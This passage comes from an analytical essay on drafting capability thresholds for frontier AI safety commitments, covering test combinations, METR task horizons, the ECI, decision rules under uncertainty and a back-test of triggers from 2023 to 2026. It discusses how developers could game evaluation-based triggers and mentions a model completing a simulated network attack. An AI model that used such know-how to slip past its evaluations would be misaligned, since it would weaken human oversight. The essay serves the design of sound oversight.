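A rule of "at least two" falls between these. Suppose a developer uses three tests with independent errors, each of which gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless models and misses 30% of dangerous ones.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed alarms |
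|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 10% | 30% |
| Any of the three | 27% | 3% |
| At least two of the three | 3% | 22% |
| All three | 0.1% | 66% |

A trigger that requires at least two of three tests to cross the threshold gives fewer false alarms and fewer misses than a single test, though it requires running two more tests. In practice the gain is smaller, because the errors are not independent. Weak elicitation lowers all the scores together, and three coding tests are hardly better than one. It would be better to combine measures with different weaknesses, such as a public benchmark, a private test run by outsiders and a record of how the company's own staff use the model. Letting any one measure set off the trigger then suits a commitment to closer testing, where a false alarm does little harm, while requiring at least two suits a commitment to halt.

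### Set the line relative to the best models

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum's similar definition covers a model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. On 18 November 2026, a threshold of this kind on the ECI would have been about 153. Epoch AI lists that score for Gemini 3 Pro, which was the best model when Google DeepMind released it exactly a year earlier.

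Nobody has to update such a line by hand, and it can't become too easy for the leaders. But the range of scores it covers depends on the speed of progress. If the best score rises by 15 points a year, the rule covers every model within 15 points of the leader. If it rises by 5, the rule covers only models within 5 points, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Companies also find the rule hard to plan around, since a rival's release can move them in or out of scope. That partly explains why regulators more often use computing power, revenue or spending.

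The bigger problem for safety is that a relative threshold rises as the best models improve, while the level of capability that is dangerous stays the same. Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in April 2026. At some point in 2027 it will probably be more than a year behind the best models, but it will be just as good at attacking networks. Brundage and colleagues use their definition to decide which developers need an audit, which is sensible, but it would be a poor way to decide when developers can remove safeguards.

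Comparing a new model with one named older model avoids that drift. In a reply to the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a commenter writing for METR conceded that METR's margins of error are large, but said they come mostly from uncertainty about the task set, so differences between models are generally significant. A trigger of "a longer horizon than Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks" is therefore easier to settle than one of "a horizon above 12 hours". Someone still has to establish how dangerous the older model is, which is also the weak point of G42's rule.

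### Name an independent measurer

If a commitment names the evaluator, the company can't pick the most convenient figure. METR is the obvious choice for task horizons, but it has not agreed to the job. It tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and some models never get one. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared on the chart 15 days after its release, Claude Opus 4.5 after 25 days and Gemini 3 Pro after 77. In May 2026 the chart had no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. These delays and gaps are reasonable for a research group, but a commitment would need a contract with deadlines and funding.

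Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they audit may end up approving everything, as happened in finance before 2008. They list three other ways to fund audits (payment by insurers, a pool run by a regulator and an industry levy) but don't recommend one. They recommend standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. Several of them work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they have a stake in the proposal. They openly acknowledge a shortage of staff, though, and estimate that only a few hundred people outside the companies work full-time on testing the safety of leading models.

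Even a careful outside evaluator depends on what the company shares. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on OpenAI's statements about how it had trained the model and what abilities it expected. Painter wants more outside review of how companies interpret their results. According to Painter, companies' public reports can easily end up exploring what a model can do without stating that testers found an upper limit by giving it harder tasks until it failed. The measurer named in a trigger should therefore also decide whether the result crosses the threshold.

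### Agree on how to replace a test

METR's template requires a committee to approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect. The developer must publish the change and keep a log of earlier versions. These requirements expose a change made for the developer's convenience but don't prevent it. A stricter rule would specify at the start the conditions for retiring a test, how long the old and new tests run side by side, and how the threshold carries over to the new one.

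METR's change of tasks in January 2026 shows why the third matters. It raised the estimate for GPT-5 to 3 hours 34 minutes, which is over a three-hour line. The estimates for o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by a geometric mean of about 30%. Raising the line by the same 30%, to about 3 hours 54 minutes, would have kept GPT-5 below it.

Moving the threshold to match a revised estimate keeps the trigger as strict as it was, but it also preserves any error in the old tasks. If the drafter chose three hours because of what a model can do in three hours of real work, the threshold should stay at three hours and the better estimate should be compared with it. Either choice is defensible, but the drafter has to make it before anyone knows which models it affects.

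A replacement test can also saturate quickly. The task set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) was nearly saturated the month after it came out, by METR's own account. A developer would need to have the next test in development when it adopts the current one.

A composite index takes in new tests more smoothly, which is one reason Anterola and colleagues chose the ECI. They want someone to check how each addition affects the result. Old models' scores still change slightly. One Epoch AI table lists Gemini 3 Pro at 153.06, while another, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, lists it at 153.99. The model would pass a threshold of 153.5 in only one of these tables, so a commitment needs to specify which edition of the index counts.

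### Decide what a missing result means

Unless a trigger specifies what happens when a result is missing, a missing result has the same effect as a low score. METR's template instead requires a developer that cannot rule out a dangerous ability to install the matching safeguards or halt. Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings should expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A drafter could combine the two ideas by making a result expire when the developer releases a stronger model, and having the trigger fire unless the developer gets a new result within a fixed time.

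The developer then has a reason to pay for a good test instead of avoiding one. But the developer can also be penalized for someone else's delay. With a 60-day limit, Gemini 3 Pro would have set off the trigger only because METR took 77 days to publish a figure.

When no reliable measurement is available, a trigger can use a projection from the trend for a short time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on 5 February 2026. If horizons double every four months, the leading model would have reached 16 hours around 27 March. Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, the first model for which METR had no reliable reading, on 7 April. A 16-hour trigger based on this projection would have fired slightly early, as a default should. METR says it cannot rule out a sharp break in the trend, so a projection should replace a measurement for a few months at most.

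### How sure should a developer be before acting?

Most disputes about triggers come down to a reading that might or might not be over the line. A simple calculation can settle what to do. Let $p$ be the probability that the model has crossed the line. Let $F$ be the cost of a false alarm, which means paying for a safeguard that nobody needed, and let $M$ be the cost of a missed alarm, which is the harm the safeguard would have prevented. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, and waiting has an expected cost of $pM$. Acting is cheaper when

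$$pM > (1-p)F, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If missing a real danger is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of danger passes 10%. If the two are equally bad, it should wait until the probability passes 50%.

Take a line at 16 hours and Claude Opus 4.6, with its central estimate of 12 hours and its 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. Suppose that the logarithm of the true horizon follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) around the central estimate. A 95% interval spans 2 × 1.96 standard deviations, so

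$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 66-\ln 5}{2\times 1.96} \approx 0.66$$

$$P(\text{horizon}>16) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 16-\ln 12}{0.66}\right) = 1-\Phi(0.44) \approx 0.33$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations. The chance is about one in three. With the 10% bar, the developer acts, even though the central estimate is below the line.

The approximation is crude because the interval is lopsided: its middle on a logarithmic scale is 18 hours, not 12. The interval also leaves out some errors that METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines, including noise in the task lengths. The next table keeps the same spread and changes only the central estimate.

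| Central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | Chance of more than 16 hours | Act if M is nine times F? | Act if M equals F? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (published figure) | 33% | Yes | No |
| 18 hours (middle of the interval) | 58% | Yes | Yes |
| 7 hours 38 minutes (corrected for noisy task lengths) | 13% | Yes | No |
| 7 hours 11 minutes (private tasks only) | 11% | Yes | No |

With a 10% threshold, people whose best estimates differ by more than a factor of two would still agree on what to do. But two of the estimates are only just above 10%, so people would disagree again if the threshold were slightly higher.

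With a spread this wide, a trigger set to fire at a 10% chance that the horizon exceeds 16 hours would fire when the central estimate reaches about 7 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the developer would act about five months earlier than if it waited for the central estimate to reach 16 hours. If testers halved the spread, the trigger would fire at a central estimate of about 10.5 hours. A company that found the trigger too strict could therefore loosen it legitimately by paying for more precise measurement.

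A company that waits until the lower limit of a 95% interval passes the threshold acts only when the probability that the threshold has been crossed reaches 97.5%. That makes sense only if a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a missed crossing, and it lets the company gain time by keeping its measurement imprecise. Anterola and colleagues' trigger for biology is more cautious. It would fire if the 90th percentile of the estimated help to attackers passed a set level, which means acting on a 10% chance that the help exceeds that level.

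The rule would also have simplified the argument over whether Anthropic's models had doubled their pace. Based on METR's published interval, the chance that they had was somewhat under a half. A company that considered a missed alarm twice as bad as a false one would have acted once the chance reached one third, without having to decide who was right.

### Who sets the two costs?

With this formula, the dispute is over the values of $F$ and $M$. A developer bears most of $F$ itself, while other people would suffer most of $M$, so a company that counted only its own losses would set the bar too high. Estimates of $M$, such as the dollar figures for cyber harm, are also very rough. But the people who write a commitment need to agree only on the ratio of $F$ to $M$, and they can do so before they know which model the commitment will affect.

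Different actions also need different thresholds. Suppose a missed alarm would cost $1 billion and, for simplicity, that each response would prevent all of that loss. A $1 million round of testing is worth it once the probability that the danger is real reaches 0.1%, a $100 million safeguard at 9%, and a halt that costs $1 billion at 50%. This is why a trigger might use weak public scores to start tests but require better evidence for a halt.

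The formula needs a probability, and a single benchmark rarely provides one for a real danger. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose a Bayesian network, which links many uncertain quantities and updates them when new evidence arrives. For phishing, the network could combine how convincing and well personalised a model's messages are, how many an attacker can send and how well AI-based filters stop them. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be "quantitative, even while accounting for uncertainty", so that people can tell when they are getting close to one. Such a network can use evidence that a benchmark leaves out, but somebody has to supply a probability for every link, and a company could adjust those probabilities as easily as it could reinterpret a written threshold.

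### How would such triggers have done since 2023?

The table applies five candidate triggers to the record. The last column gives the time until a developer said it had reached, or could not rule out having reached, a related threshold. It uses two such statements, both from Anthropic. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and in November 2026 it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. OpenAI also took precautions in biology, treating ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025 and GPT-5 as High in August. Using those dates instead of May 2025 would lengthen the first warning by two or three months.

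| Trigger | When it would have fired | Whose figures | How disputable | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model outscores expert virologists (22%) on the VCT | August 2024, GPT-4o at about 30% | Scores collected by Anterola and colleagues | Well over the line, but approximate, and testers may have run it later | 9 months before ASL-3 |
| At least a 10% chance of a 50% horizon above 16 hours | 20 February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | METR | Very uncertain estimate (11% to 58%), but always over the bar | About 9 months before the acceleration statement |
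| An ECI score of 160 | 23 April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 | Epoch AI | Interval of 159.0 to 164.9 includes the line | About 7 months before the acceleration statement |
| A first complete attack on the simulated company network | April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | Little room for dispute | Anthropic had no cyber threshold to compare |
| Progress at five times the baseline for three months | Never; 2.7 times for Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's index | 3.3 times with a closer comparison model, still far below | None |

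The VCT trigger probably gave too much warning. Anterola and colleagues list no significant help from GPT-4o to would-be attackers. A developer that bought expensive safeguards in August 2024 would have paid for them for most of a year before anyone had reason to think they were necessary. The timing would have been good if the trigger had prompted closer testing instead.

The decision rule gives the horizon trigger its lead. A trigger on the central estimate would not have fired until 8 May, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, and the developer would then have relied on a figure in the range that METR calls unreliable. The decision rule would not have fired for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, even on the original tasks, with their upper limit of just over 20 hours. By the same approximation, that model had about a one-in-forty chance of exceeding 16 hours.

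The date on which an ECI trigger fires depends on how the commitment treats the margin of error. GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scored 158.6 with an upper limit of 161.2. A trigger requiring only a 10% chance that the score had reached 160 would therefore have fired seven weeks before one based on the central estimate. The lower limit had still not reached 160 when Claude Fable 5 came out in June.

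The network attack is the least disputable of the five, because a model either completes all 32 steps or doesn't. But Anthropic, whose model would have set off this trigger, had not promised to do anything in response. According to Anterola and colleagues, version 2.2 of its policy deferred a decision on a cyber threshold, and version 3.0 dropped the category.

The fivefold trigger would have missed the acceleration at Anthropic. Anterola and colleagues derived it from OpenAI's wording, which describes progress in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months. They show that five times the normal pace for three months produces the same extra progress as twice the normal pace for a year: $(5-1)\times\frac{3}{12} = (2-1)\times 1$. A company moving at twice the normal pace can therefore make as much extra progress without ever setting off the fivefold trigger.

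A trigger set at a lower multiple, such as 1.5 times the old rate, would have fired on the ECI but not on METR's task horizon. Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's task horizon sped up by 40% that October. Epoch AI's analysis also includes a model from November 2025, so the finding came at least 19 months after the April 2024 change.

The choice of baseline could have caused even more trouble. In Epoch AI's table, the record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024. With that year as the baseline, a trigger set at five times the baseline rate would have required a rise of less than 2 points a year and would have fired almost immediately.

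### Hindsight in the back-test

This comparison makes the triggers look better than it should, because anyone choosing them now knows what happened. The ECI did not exist before late 2025, and METR published its first horizons in March 2025. A drafter in 2023 would more likely have chosen MMLU or HumanEval, and either would have been nearly saturated within a year or so. In May 2024, GPT-4o scored 85.7% on MMLU and 91.0% on HumanEval.

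The exact thresholds are also convenient choices. With an ECI threshold of 155 instead of 160, GPT-5.2 Pro would have set off the trigger on 11 December 2025, giving 11 months of warning instead of 7. With a threshold of 163, no model would have set it off by early June 2026, leaving at most 5 months of warning. The record before 2026 gave no reason to choose 160 over 155 or 163.

Anthropic's two statements are also weak evidence of when the danger arose. When it made the first, the company had not established that the danger was present, and in the second it did not say that it had reached the threshold. A trigger that fires nine months before a cautious announcement may come years before the danger or slightly after it. The back-test can show which triggers people would have argued over, but not which of them would have prevented harm.

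### Precise rules or judgement?

The usual objection to rules like these is that their precision lets a company know exactly what to avoid. If the threshold is a task horizon of 16 hours on a known set of tasks, a developer can hold back a release, test on a small budget or train in a way that changes the result. *How to game the METR plot* warns that training can also change the result by accident. A company that meets the rule's literal terms can also stop looking for dangers the rule doesn't cover.

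Vague rules have the opposite weakness, since a company can reinterpret them without changing the test. xAI exempted a coding model from xAI's own limit because of the model's intended use, and Anthropic and an outside researcher interpreted the same acceleration clause differently. Using numbers doesn't by itself prevent this. Jackson and colleagues quote a threshold from Magic's policy that a model meets if it cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws at least tenfold. The figure is exact, but there is no agreed way to measure that cost.

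Drafters can reduce gaming without making the rule vague by keeping the test questions secret while publishing the threshold, the probability that triggers action, the deadline and the default. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own metrics and keep some of their methods private, so a company would know the consequences of a high reading but not how to avoid one. Outsiders would then have to trust the auditor's reading.

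Any fixed rule will sometimes fire for a harmless model, so some judgement is still needed. Brundage and colleagues mention regulators with enough technical knowledge to grant exemptions quickly. Painter describes an escape clause from the earliest proposals for such policies. Under this clause, a developer may continue past its threshold if it thinks others have already made the world dangerous and that stopping would make things worse, but it has to notify the authorities, call for government intervention and tell its staff and the public why.

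In both cases the rule applies by default, whereas under most current policies nothing happens until someone inside the company makes the case for acting. A company can still argue for an exception, but it has to do so openly, before a deadline, and to somebody who can refuse.
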